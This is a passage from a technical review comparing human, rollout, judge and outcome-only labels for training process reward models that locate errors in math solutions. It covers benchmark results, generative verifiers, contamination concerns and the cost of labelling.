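If the PRM trained on human labels loses points by rejecting flawed solutions with right answers, it should lose the most where such solutions are most common. Among the benchmarks in this table whose solutions people checked, they are most common in OlympiadBench, but this PRM did slightly better there than the other two. Omni-MATH, where the rate was 43.4%, was not part of the best-of-8 test.

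Most of the one-point lead for rollout labels comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science problems, where the gap is 13 problems. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks to about 0.4 points. The mechanism that Zhang and colleagues describe must put a model that finds errors well at some disadvantage, but these results don't show that it caused the reversal, because much of the reversal comes from a few problems on one small benchmark.

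How often a PRM behaves like an ORM and gives its lowest score to the last step evidently depends on more than the source of its labels. Rollout labels seem likely to encourage this, because the last step's label is simply whether the answer is right. But the PRM that Zhang's team trained on Math-Shepherd did it in only 9.8% of solutions, compared with 26.8% for the one they trained on PRM800K and 44.5% for the PRM from Wang's team.

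### Combining the step scores

In the best-of-8 results so far, each solution's score is the product of its step scores. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the lowest step score and with the last one, and the ranking of the label sources changed.

| Training labels | Lowest score | Product | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, Math-Shepherd | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Rollout, the team's own | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
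| Judge | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Human, PRM800K | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |

If each solution's score is its lowest step score, human and judge labels tie for first place and the team's rollout labels come last. Rollout labels come first and human labels last if the score of the final step is used instead.

The last score suits rollout labels because they estimate the chance of eventual success. Suppose a PRM trained on rollout labels scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The second step is correct but leaves a difficult calculation, which the later steps complete correctly. The product of the scores is 0.34 and the lowest is 0.5, so both rules penalize the solution for the difficulty of a calculation that has already been done. The last score, 0.95, reflects the completed calculation.

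A PRM trained to recognize false steps has the opposite problem. If it gives the second step 0.1 because the step is false, the whole solution should score low, regardless of the last step. Using only the last step's score discards this information.

When each source is used with its best rule, the team's rollout labels lead with 66.7%, against 65.6% for both human labels and judge labels. Of the four sources, only the rollout labels beat the majority vote, by half a point. But a PRM used only for its last score functions as an ORM, which Zhang and colleagues note is a departure from a PRM's purpose. The result is good evidence that training on outcomes helps a model choose right answers, but it provides little evidence about finding errors.

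On solutions from the 72-billion-parameter solver, the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels again did worst with the last score, getting 68.6% of problems right, compared with 69.2% with the lowest score and 69.4% with the product of the scores. For the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, the choice among these three made almost no difference (69.3% to 69.5%).

### Harder problems

The average F1 also hides a change of order. Rollout labels gave the best error-finder on grade-school problems and the worst on Olympiad problems.

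| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Rollout, the team's own | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, F1 fell by about 54 points with either set of rollout labels, but by only 25 with judge labels and 24 with human labels. Training on human labels therefore generalized well to problems much harder than the labelled ones, which all came from MATH.

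The two PRMs trained on rollout labels both located few errors on Omni-MATH, but they differed in how many correct solutions they accepted. The one trained on Math-Shepherd located 4.0% of the errors and accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions. The one trained on the team's own rollouts located 12.1% of the errors and accepted 54.4% of the correct solutions. A likely reason for the difference is the difficulty of the training problems. Math-Shepherd's problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and its completer had learned the questions in advance. The team drew on a pool of about 500,000 problems. If their completers often failed on the harder ones, many correct steps would have been labeled as errors.

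ProcessBench's usual cut-off, tuned on GSM8K, may exaggerate the drop in performance on harder problems. A PRM that predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer should give lower scores on Olympiad problems, even to correct steps, because fewer solutions succeed there. More correct steps will then fall below a cut-off chosen for GSM8K. Scores from a PRM that predicts whether each step is correct should shift less. Choosing a separate cut-off for each subset would show how much of the drop comes from using the GSM8K cut-off throughout.

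Average F1 rose from 28.9 with Math-Shepherd to 40.1 with Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts. They took this as a sign that a larger dataset helps, but the two datasets also differ in their problems, solvers and completers. Even with 3 million rollout samples, F1 on OlympiadBench was only 17.9.

### What else separates the human labels

The PRM trained on PRM800K differs from the other three in its training solutions as well as its labels, and only some of these differences favour it over the others.

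Some differences between the datasets put the human labels at a disadvantage. The human-labelled dataset is smaller, covers one collection of problems and contains only GPT-4's mistakes, whereas Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions in ProcessBench. Qwen models also wrote the solutions behind the team's rollout and judge labels, so the PRMs trained on those labels saw solutions more like the ones in the test.

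The selection of convincing wrong solutions gives the human labels an advantage. If its estimated 2.6-fold gain applied here, PRM800K's 264,000 samples would be worth about 690,000 ordinary ones, still fewer than the 860,000 in the team's own sets. The quantity of data therefore doesn't explain the lead. But the multiplier can't capture the full effect of selection, because convincing mistakes may teach a PRM to detect subtle errors that are rare in even a large set of ordinary samples.

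Selection also changed the proportion of flawed solutions, and this may matter more. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, so a PRM trained on them learns to predict errors often. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on human labels located 35.7% of the errors and accepted 87.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 24.7% and 97.1% for the PRM trained on judge labels.

The ordinary averages of those two accuracies are 61.5% for human labels and 60.9% for judge labels. On Omni-MATH, they are about 58% and 59%. Human labels' lead of 8 to 11 points in F1 on the two hardest subsets therefore comes entirely from a better balance between strictness and leniency, which raises the harmonic mean. With judge labels, a stricter cut-off or more flawed solutions in the training set might have closed much of the gap.

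This doesn't show that the two kinds of label are equally good. The ordinary average is also a poor score, because an evaluator that approves everything gets 50%, and these figures don't show how many errors the PRM trained on judge labels would find at a stricter setting. On MATH, the source of all the human-labelled problems, human labels lead by about 5 points even on the ordinary average.

### Different labels on the same solutions

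The judge and rollout labels give the cleanest comparison in the study because they cover the same 860,000 samples. Training on judge labels gave scores 13 points lower than training on rollout labels on GSM8K, but 2 points higher on MATH, 20 higher on OlympiadBench and 16 higher on Omni-MATH. Only the labels changed, so they must account for these differences, apart from chance variation between training runs.

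Even this result comes from one judge and one set of completers. Other completers would have produced different rollout labels, and a stronger judge would probably have produced better labels.

Studies comparing human and automatic labels on the same solutions have mostly checked the labels themselves. On PRM800K steps, between 61% and 83% of rollout labels matched the human ones. *Athena* reported the higher figures and the noise-aware study the lower ones. Rollouts would therefore have changed a large share of PRM800K's labels, so the labels plausibly account for part of the lead in F1. These checks can't show how large that part is, because a PRM can sometimes become more accurate than its labels.

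Two training experiments come close to comparing human and synthetic labels directly. In the first, however, Lightman's team used a large PRM in place of human labelers. In the second, Gadetsky's team trained PRMs with and without PRM800K's human labels, but their best-of-8 results were almost the same.

A more decisive experiment would relabel PRM800K's solutions with rollouts and with a judge, train one PRM on each new set of labels and one on the original human labels, and test all three on ProcessBench. It would need no new annotators because the human labels already exist. The solver, the problems and the selection of solutions would be the same for all three PRMs, so any difference in F1 would come from the labels.

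### Filtered synthetic labels

The human labels lost their lead when Zhang and colleagues released a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained entirely on automatic labels that had passed consensus filtering. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives the share of first errors located and the share of correct solutions accepted.

| ProcessBench subset | Human labels, PRM800K | Filtered rollout and judge labels |
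|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% / 95.3% | 72.0% / 96.4% |
| MATH | 48.0% / 90.1% | 68.0% / 90.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% / 87.3% | 55.7% / 85.5% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% / 86.3% | 55.2% / 83.0% |

The released PRM located 19 to 25 percentage points more of the errors, while its acceptance of correct solutions changed by at most about 3 points, so the gain here didn't come from stricter judging. It was well ahead even on MATH, where human labels should have had the advantage.

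The result shows that a PRM can beat one trained on PRM800K, the best-known human dataset, without people labeling any steps. It doesn't show that filtered automatic labels are better than human ones, because the released PRM was also trained on far more problems, and on solutions from models more like those in the test. It also leaves open whether adding PRM800K to the filtered data would help further. Zhang and colleagues list the use of existing human labels among the questions they had hardly explored.

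In best-of-8, the released PRM was right on 67.6% of problems, 1.4 points better than the majority vote. It lost that advantage with 64 solutions per problem on the harder mix of benchmarks, where it scored 56.1% against 56.3% for the vote, and on solutions from the 72-billion-parameter solver, where it scored 69.9% against 70.2%.

### Solutions from stronger models

Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, is a harder test than ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues scored evaluators on it using the same first-error measure.

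| Evaluator | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters, filtered labels | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion, filtered labels | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The tests included no PRM trained only on PRM800K or only on Math-Shepherd, so the results don't show whether human labels or rollout labels work better on this material. They do show that some of the benefit of filtering remains. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered labels scored twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge used in the filtering.

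Pandit and colleagues put random guessing at 50 and describe the Qwen PRMs as performing well below it. That baseline fits a yes-or-no question, but this task also requires identifying the step that contains the error. The solutions average about nine steps, so an evaluator that flipped a coin to decide whether a solution was flawed and then picked a step at random would score about 10. By that standard, the Qwen PRMs do find real errors, while Skywork's PRM is no better than chance.

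The Qwen PRMs also did badly at judging every step. The smaller one scored 42.4 and the larger one 35.5, both below the 50 expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Hard2Verify counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, but Zhang's team removed all steps after the first error from the PRMs' training data. The PRMs therefore never learned how to score such steps, which may explain some of their failure on this task.

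How well evaluators found errors also depended on which model had made them. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions, and all three found errors most easily in those of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Zhou and colleagues cite a related finding that evaluators trained on older models' solutions do poorly on newer models' solutions. This problem could affect evaluators trained on any dataset in the Qwen comparison, regardless of the label source. Those trained on PRM800K may be the most vulnerable, because all its errors come from one 2023 model.

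General-purpose models released later in 2025 did much better on Hard2Verify without training as evaluators. Qwen3-8B scored 34.3, slightly more than the specialized Qwen PRM of similar size, while gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6 and GPT-5 scored 69.7. More reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B considerably when judging every step, raising its score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. But taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks barely improved the smaller gpt-oss-20B's results.

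Zhang and colleagues chose their judge before any of these models existed, so judge labels from a current model could be far more accurate than the ones in their comparison. Stronger completers would improve rollout labels less on problems like these, because rollout labelling requires a final answer to check, and almost four fifths of the solutions in Hard2Verify answer open-ended questions.

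## Evaluators trained with few or no step labels

A generative PRM writes an analysis before giving its verdict, whereas the PRMs in the January 2025 comparison score each step directly. Since 2025, developers have built generative PRMs on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several of these evaluators beat the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, despite training on a small fraction of those labels or none. The source of the labels may matter less for these evaluators, but they also use different base models and training methods.

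### How to train an evaluator that writes

One method is to fine-tune an evaluator on filtered analyses. A developer prompts a reasoning model to check a solution step by step, samples several analyses and keeps those whose verdicts match the labels. The developer then trains the evaluator to reproduce these analyses by next-word prediction. The labels determine which analyses go into the training set, but the evaluator learns mostly from another model's text.

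In reinforcement learning, the evaluator writes its own analyses during training. It earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples $G$ analyses of the same solution and compares each reward with the group's average. In its simplest form, analysis $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If only one of four analyses receives the reward, it scores 0.75 and the others score −0.25. Training makes the words of the successful analysis more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four receive the same reward, every score is 0 and the evaluator learns nothing from that solution.

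Neither method checks the analysis, so a lucky guess can pass as good reasoning. More detailed labels make this rarer. Random guessing gets the verdict on a whole solution right half the time, but it gets all the step labels in an eight-step solution right only once in 256 tries.

### Eight thousand human labels

*Process Reward Models That Think* uses human labels to filter the training data for its evaluator, ThinkPRM. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, analysed solutions from PRM800K, and the researchers kept 1,000 analyses that matched the human label on every step and weren't too long. These cover 8,099 labelled steps, about 1% of PRM800K, and only 625 are wrong. The researchers used more than 8,099 labels, because they also needed labels to reject the other analyses.

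ThinkPRM is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these analyses. DeepSeek had already trained the Qwen model on the output of its reasoning model R1. The classifier used for comparison was trained from the same base model on the whole PRM800K training set, which has 712,000 labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM beat the classifier by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Both were fine-tuned only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM was also better at choosing answers to doctoral-level physics questions (by 8 points) and programming problems (by 4.5).

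The ProcessBench result may not use the standard F1. The paper reports a score of 39.1 for random guessing on OlympiadBench, which is far too high for a task that requires finding the exact first wrong step, so it probably used a looser measure.

To test what the human step labels contributed, the researchers built a second training set without them, keeping an analysis whenever its last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. This looser filter produced 128,000 analyses, compared with 65,000 for the filter that used human labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set and used each model to guide a solver's search on MATH problems. The model trained on the smaller set did substantially better, so accurate step labels still mattered when the evaluator wrote out its reasoning. The researchers suggest rollout labels as a substitute for human ones but didn't test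 them as a filter in this experiment.

### Rollout labels for evaluators that write

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, changed how rollouts become labels. If $\hat v_t$ is the completer's success rate after step $t$, the relative progress of that step is

$$P_t = \frac{\hat v_t}{\hat v_{t-1}}$$

and a step counts as correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. Suppose the completer solves the shirt problem 90% of the time from scratch and recovers from the false first step in three of eight continuations. The ratio is 0.375/0.9, or 0.42, so the step counts as wrong, whereas the usual hard label would pass it. On a hard problem, a step that lowers the success rate only from 10% to 9% has a ratio of 0.9 and passes.

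The team sampled 32 to 128 continuations per step, with more for harder problems. QwQ-32B then analysed each step and wrote a short program to check it. The team ran the program and gave QwQ the result before it reached a verdict. Consensus filtering removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, all on problems from MATH.

The 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one analysis per step and 80.5 with a vote over eight. An evaluator trained on the same data without the analyses and programs scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the analyses. With eight votes, an evaluator trained to write only analyses scored 78.8, while one trained only to write and run programs scored 69.6.

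Changing the label rule had much less effect. Ordinary hard labels gave 73.2, and requiring each step not to lower the success rate gave 72.3. But QwQ's verdicts had filtered the labels, which probably made the rules more alike in practice. The 15-point gain over the evaluator without analyses also includes whatever GenPRM learned from text written by a much larger model.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided that second problem in *STEPWISER* by using reinforcement learning to train the evaluator on its own analyses. They first taught Qwen2.5 models to divide their solutions into coherent chunks, then sampled 16 continuations from each chunk. The table gives ProcessBench F1 for 7-billion-parameter evaluators that share a base model.

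| How rollouts set the label | Classifier, verdict only | Analysis first, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one continuation succeeds | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio of success rates after and before the chunk | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Success rate combined with its change | 39.7 | 61.9 |

The two columns differ in training method and in whether the evaluator writes an analysis. Xiong's team separated these effects for the ratio labels. Reinforcement learning without an analysis scored 47.9, so switching to reinforcement learning and adding the analysis each contributed about 12 points. The full method's score also fell to 47.9 when correct and wrong chunks were not balanced in the training data, because the evaluator came to approve most steps.

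Replacing the ordinary hard label with the best alternative added 8 points for the evaluators that wrote analyses but less than 1 for the classifier. A model that can reason about a step may make more use of a good label. However, the same three label rules gave nearly equal scores with a 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator, from 34.8 to 36.2.

Writing an analysis doesn't always help. When Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on filtered analyses instead of using reinforcement learning, it scored 23.1, slightly below the classifier's 24.1. Rahman and colleagues, who trained on judge labels without known answers, also got a higher F1 from verdicts alone. Fine-tuning on analyses may have been enough for ThinkPRM and GenPRM because they started from models that had already learned to reason at length, while both of these teams started from ordinary instruction-following models.

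### Labelling every step with the outcome

A developer can train a PRM without collecting step labels by labeling every step with the solution's final outcome. This is in effect a rollout label with one continuation, since the rest of the solution is one attempt from that step. Over many solutions, the loss is lowest when the PRM predicts the solver's chance of success from each step. But individual labels are very noisy, because one late mistake causes all the correct steps before it to be labeled wrong.

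Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, trained a classifier on such labels and gave it a way to discount them. For each step, it outputs the probabilities $p^r$ for right, $p^w$ for wrong and $p^b$ for a "buffer", which add up to 1. If the label is "correct", the loss is

$$-\log\left(p^r + \beta\, p^b\right)$$

where $\beta$ is randomly 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. For the label "wrong", $p^w$ replaces $p^r$. Suppose the classifier gives a false step $p^r = 0.1$ and $p^b = 0.6$, but the solution happened to reach the right answer. The loss is 2.3 when the buffer doesn't count and about 0.36 when it does, so the bad label has less influence. The random switch keeps the classifier from putting all its probability in the buffer. On the last step, the buffer never counts and the loss has extra weight, because the outcome label is most reliable there.

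FreePRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions without their rollout labels, scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. In the January 2025 comparison, PRMs with the same base model scored 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels. FreePRM generates no written analysis, so written reasoning can't explain its score.

The special loss may explain much of the result. On a fifth of the data, plain outcome labels gave 28.5, the buffer raised this to 34.3, and extra weight on the last step raised it to 49.1. Sun and colleagues didn't try the same loss with rollout or human labels, which might have benefited as much from it.

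The score also varied erratically with the amount of data, from 49.1 with a fifth of the data to 41.7 with two fifths and 53.0 with all of it. This makes the 3.5-point gap to the PRM trained on human labels hard to interpret. The difference was clearer on OlympiadBench, where FreePRM located 27.4% of the errors and accepted 67.8% of the correct solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels located 35.7% and accepted 87.3%.

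### Rewarding only the outcome prediction

The strongest result without step labels comes from TIPS, the method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026). The evaluator reads a problem and a solution, writes an analysis, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if this prediction is correct. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO makes the whole response more or less likely, including the analysis and the step labels.

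An evaluator built on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, reached 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions to problems from MATH's training set. GenPRM's 32-billion-parameter version had scored 77.6 with one analysis and 82.6 with eight votes. Among the prompted models in the paper, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus 79.3, while o1-mini, from 2024, scored 87.9, higher than all of these.

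Two doctoral-level annotators also checked the output of the Qwen3-4B-Instruct version for 60 ProcessBench solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 of those 47 it also explained the error accurately.

### How a reward for the outcome could teach step checking

When an evaluator can't tell at a glance whether a long solution's answer is right, an analysis that finds the false step will usually lead to a correct prediction, while one that misses it often won't. Rewarding correct predictions therefore favours careful checking of the steps, even though nobody has labelled them.

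Fan and colleagues express this as a bound on information, measured in bits. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the analysis and $R$ the evaluator's internal representation before it writes anything. If the evaluator predicts the outcome wrongly with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \;\ge\; H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the analysis adds about the step labels. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the remaining error rate, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known. If these are 1, 0.47 (for a 10% error rate) and 0.1 bits, the analysis must add at least 0.43 bits about the step labels.

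The bound doesn't guarantee that the evaluator can locate an error. The outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right-hand side is at most one bit, while identifying one of eight equally likely steps takes three bits. An evaluator could also solve the problem again, compare the two answers and conclude that some step must be wrong. Its analysis would then contain information about the step labels as a set without identifying the wrong step.

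In experiments, whether outcome rewards taught evaluators to locate errors depended on the base model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome predictions improved quickly, but ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that the evaluator learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome. A version of the model distilled from R1 improved at both tasks and stayed stable.

The analysis was also essential. When the team told Qwen3-4B-Instruct to give labels without an analysis, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 points. With one, it started at 63.8 and rose by 13.9.

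This may reconcile TIPS with a less favourable result in *STEPWISER*, where RL-TANGO, another evaluator trained only on outcomes, scored 43.9 and the best evaluator trained on rollout labels scored 61.9. RL-TANGO was built on Qwen2.5-7B, the kind of model on which TIPS was unstable. RL-TANGO was also trained alongside a solver that was still learning, so the two evaluators differed in more than their labels.

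### What the base models could already do

Much of this ability existed before any evaluator training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.8 when prompted without further training, compared with 56.5 for the older PRM trained on PRM800K and 59.1 in Fan's table for ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter version. Fan's team trained a classifier from the same Qwen3 model on SCAN's cleaned rollout labels, and it scored 61.7, slightly below the prompted model.

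The team also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve problems, rewarding right answers, to find out whether TIPS merely makes a model better at mathematics. The table compares ProcessBench F1 with accuracy on AIME 2026, an American competition.

| Model | ProcessBench F1 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | 63.8 | 53.3% |
| Same model, trained to solve problems | 62.8 | 55.8% |
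| Same model, trained with TIPS | 77.7 | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 60.3 | 80.0% |
| Same model, trained with TIPS | 85.2 | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, prompted | 80.3 | 86.7% |

Training the model to solve problems didn't improve its checking, and TIPS hardly changed its solving, so the gain in F1 doesn't come from better mathematics. But some of it may come from using existing ability more reliably. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored only 52.1 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 70.1 on the harder ones of MATH, which is odd for a model that solves most AIME problems. ThinkPRM reported that prompted reasoning models often looped, ran out of space or misformatted their verdicts, and that light fine-tuning fixed much of this in most of the models it tested. Qwen3-4B-Thinking may have had similar trouble.

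Best-of-8 results also suggest that Qwen3-4B-Thinking largely had the ability before TIPS. When prompted, it chose a correct answer on 72.8% of problems, and TIPS raised this to only 73.3%. A majority vote was correct on 67.8%.

The improvement can't come only from newer base models, because analyses helped even when the base model and labels stayed the same. All comparisons in this table use ProcessBench F1.

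| Base model | Training labels | Verdicts only | Analysis first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | Rollout (ratio) | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Rollout and judge agree | 60.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, reinforcement learning | Outcome | 48.2 | 77.7 |

The label source plausibly matters less when the base model is capable, because the model has less to learn from the labels. A classifier trained on PRM800K had to learn what mathematical errors look like. If a model can already recognize many errors, training mainly has to reward it for checking carefully and reporting what it finds, and a few thousand labels may be enough for that. Checking the final answer can also supply the reward, as long as the answer depends closely on the steps.

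This argument explains why developers can use fewer labels, but the kind of label still matters. For ThinkPRM, filtering by human step labels worked better than filtering by outcomes, and the choice of rollout rule changed StepWiser's F1 by 8 points. None of these studies compared human, rollout, judge and outcome labels by training the same reasoning model on each for the same solutions. Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a reward for correct step labels would have improved on the 85.2 result. SPC doesn't provide this comparison for inserted errors either, because it also learned from human labels.

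### Exposure to the benchmark

ProcessBench has been public since December 2024 and takes its problems from older test sets, so later base models may have seen the problems, reference solutions or even the experts' labels during training. Fan and colleagues describe checking for overlap with the test data only in their experiments on software agents. They trained their maths evaluator on MATH's training problems, while ProcessBench uses MATH's test problems, so this training probably added little direct exposure.

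If the base model had already seen the test material, its scores would be inflated both before and after TIPS training, so this exposure would explain a high starting score better than it would explain the gain from TIPS. Still, the training could make a model rely more on solutions it remembers. The AIME 2026 results show that Qwen3-4B-Thinking can solve new problems, but they don't test whether it can find errors in new solutions.

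Hard2Verify, which is more recent and has expert labels, would be a stronger test of TIPS. A prompted Qwen3-8B scored only about half as high on it as on ProcessBench. Fan and colleagues don't report a Hard2Verify result for TIPS.

AgentProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a software agent's record of actions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking located 49.1% of first errors after training on outcomes for similar tasks, up from 43.7% before. The gain was much smaller than in mathematics, probably because an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong action, for example by never looking up a fact it needs. The outcome then gives little indication of which step was bad.

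### The remaining work for human labels

Developers can use human labels to filter training data when an outcome check would keep too many analyses that reach the right verdict by luck. ThinkPRM needed only a small set of labels for this. Developers can also use human labels to decide when to stop training. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a developer who watched only outcome accuracy would have kept training while step checking got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and the analyses start getting shorter. They say this helped in their experiments, but a developer would need some labelled steps to confirm it works on a new model or task.

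Developers can also use a sample of human labels to check an evaluator's calibration. An evaluator is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the steps it rates 80% likely to be correct are in fact correct. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports that the scores of generative PRMs tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to choose a cut-off or distinguish confident verdicts from doubtful ones. ThinkPRM was also more likely to reject later steps once it had rejected an earlier one. Developers can measure both faults with human labels, but not with final answers, which show only whether whole solutions succeed.

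Human labels are needed most for testing. ProcessBench scores depend on experts' labels even for evaluators trained without step labels. As those scores approach 90, mistakes in the labels will account for more of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so distinguishing the best evaluators may require more careful labeling than the benchmark now has.

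## What a label costs

Labelling a solution by hand usually costs hundreds of times as much as labelling it automatically. But cheap labels can be poor value if many of them are wrong or do little to make the evaluator more accurate.

The dollar figures in this section are based on assumed prices of $25 to $75 per hour of human work, $2 per hour on one GPU, and, per million generated tokens, $0.20 for a 7-billion-parameter model or $1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. These are round numbers meant to show scale.

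### People

OpenAI compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of human reviewers, who took a median of about fifty minutes per critique, at a cost of $21 to $63 each. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up. If a contractor took 30 to 90 minutes per answer to insert a bug and rank the critiques, the roughly 7,300 tampered answers in the critic's training data cost between $90,000 and $820,000.

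Step labels vary more in price because the steps vary more in difficulty. Hard2Verify reports more than 500 hours of work on 1,860 steps from competition solutions, or about 16 minutes per step, which puts each label at $7 to $20. The steps in PRM800K are much easier to read, at around 25 tokens each. If a labeler needed between 20 seconds and a minute per step, each label cost 14 cents to $1.25, and the full release of 1.09 million labels cost $150,000 to $1.4 million. Only about 800,000 of those labels are usable, which raises the cost to between 19 cents and $1.70 per usable label.

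### Rollouts

The cost of rollout labels is easier to derive. Suppose a solution has $T$ steps of $\ell$ tokens, and the completer writes $K$ continuations after each step, each as long as the rest of the original solution. The number of generated tokens is

$$K \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t)\,\ell \;=\; \frac{K\,\ell\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

Labelling a solution with ten steps of 50 tokens, using eight continuations per step, takes 18,000 tokens, or 1,800 per step label. At $0.20 per million tokens, the whole solution costs about a third of a cent to label. The token count grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a 20-step solution takes 76,000 tokens.

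A developer who needs only the first error can use binary search. If that error is at step 7 of 10, the search tests the solution up to step 5, then up to steps 8, 7 and 6, which takes 5,600 tokens. The average over ten equally likely error positions is 3.4 tests and about 6,700 tokens.

Much of that saving comes from stopping at the first error. Testing the steps in order and stopping at the first one with no successful continuation takes 5.4 tests and 13,200 tokens on average, and binary search needs half as much compute. If the error is in the first two steps, testing in order takes less compute, because binary search starts in the middle and has to work back.

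Measurements agree well with this calculation. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) used three search methods to find the first error in the same 800 flawed solutions. Solutions in their dataset average ten steps. The table shows their totals divided by 800 to give an average per solution.

| Search method | Tests per solution | Continuations per solution | Generated tokens per solution |
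|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 5.3 | 262 | 95,800 |
| Binary search | 3.3 | 167 | 53,200 |
| Adaptive binary search (EpicPRM) | 3.2 | 88 | 34,100 |

Binary search cut the number of tokens by 45%, close to the calculated 49%. The totals are much higher than in the example mainly because the first two methods sampled 48 continuations per test instead of eight.

EpicPRM, the team's own method, starts the search earlier in the solution for hard problems and later for easy ones. It also samples between 16 and 72 continuations, stopping once ten have succeeded. Together these changes cut token use by another 36%. Nearly all of the reduction came from sampling fewer continuations, since the new starting point reduced the number of tests by only 3%.

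Luo and colleagues reported a much larger gain for OmegaPRM, with about 75 times as many labels for the same computing budget. Binary search can account for only about a fourfold gain when solutions are cut into 16 pieces. The rest presumably comes from reusing failed continuations as new solutions to search.

Tree search can save tokens without saving time, because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, which makes it hard to run many at once. For this reason, Ding and colleagues did not use it for SCAN. They tested steps in order instead and stopped at the first failure. They report that SCAN uses 6% of the inference compute of ordinary rollout labelling. Two likely reasons are that its completer is small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and that it does not sample continuations for solutions with right answers.

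GPU time gives a more complete measure of cost. SCAN's larger dataset took 374.5 GPU hours for 197,000 solutions. At $2 per GPU hour, that is about $750, or 0.4 cents per solution. EpicPRM's dataset took four A100 GPUs about 260 hours for 50,000 step labels, which at the same rate is roughly $2,080, or 4 cents per label. That is more than 100 times the estimate from the token formula.

Some of the difference arises because EpicPRM uses more continuations and two completers. Generating the solutions also takes GPU time. SCAN sampled 64 or 128 solutions per question in each of four runs to build its smaller dataset. If every run covered all 7,500 questions, the model wrote about 28 solutions for each one the team kept. The token formula is therefore best read as a lower bound.

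### Judges and inserted errors

For each vote, a judge reads the problem and solution, which take up $L$ tokens, and writes an analysis of $A$ tokens, so $v$ votes use $v(L + A)$ tokens. In the ten-step example, $L$ is about 600. Providers usually charge less per token for reading than for writing.

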